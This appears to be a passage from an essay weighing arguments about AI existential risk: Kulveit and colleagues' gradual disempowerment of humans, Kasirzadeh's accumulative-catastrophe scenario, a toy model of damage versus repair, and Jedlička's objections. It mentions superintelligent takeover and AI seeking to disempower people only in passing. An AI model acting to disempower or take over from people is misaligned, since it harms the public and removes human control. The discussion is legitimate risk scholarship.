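A government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive, but one that lives on taxes from AI companies has much less. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would no longer need their consent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state shared out the profits from AI, this would protect people's incomes but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

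This argument doesn't need Dung's premise 4, since no AI has to try to disempower anyone, and it doesn't need a sudden jump in ability. But it does need very capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because machines outcompete them in almost all their roles in society, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. That is at least as demanding as AGI in some respects. In the economy it is close to HLMI, because a machine has to be cheaper as well as better before competition favours it.

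The AI Impacts surveys and the evidence about cost and adoption are therefore more relevant to this argument than to Dung's. An AI that cost more per hour than a programmer wouldn't replace many programmers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, gradual disempowerment will take decades too. It might begin well before machines can do everything, but Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which the loss of influence becomes critical as an open research question. Without an answer, nobody can use a forecast of automation to predict when disempowerment will happen.

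In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes an argument that requires less of AI. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She imagines a world in 2040 in which people can no longer tell real evidence from fake, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

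None of this requires superintelligence or an AI with its own plans, and AI can already do some of it. The remaining timing claim is that companies will deploy such systems very widely and fairly soon. In her story they have done so since the late 2020s, although she says the time axis of her general model is only illustrative. The outcome also differs from Dung's, because a collapsed society might have no AI in charge.

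Little about capability remains to be proved, so the argument depends mostly on whether harm builds up faster than society repairs it. Suppose that AI adds 5 units of damage each year, that institutions repair a tenth of the existing damage each year, and that society collapses at 100 units. The damage levels off at about 50 units, and society never collapses. If AI adds 15 units a year instead, society collapses after about ten years. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that society becomes more fragile overall, and a forecast of what AI will be able to do can't establish that.

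Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar objection to both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He says that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people who lose their jobs or their independence to resist, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds. Both would make a smooth worldwide decline less likely. However, he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments could use AI to put down protests before they became effective. The historical cases are good evidence that people will resist, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed.

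Jedlička also suggests the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before anyone builds it. He calls this a "social singularity". Workers might revolt, or governments might confront each other, because they believed such AI was only a few years away. This could happen even if they were wrong.
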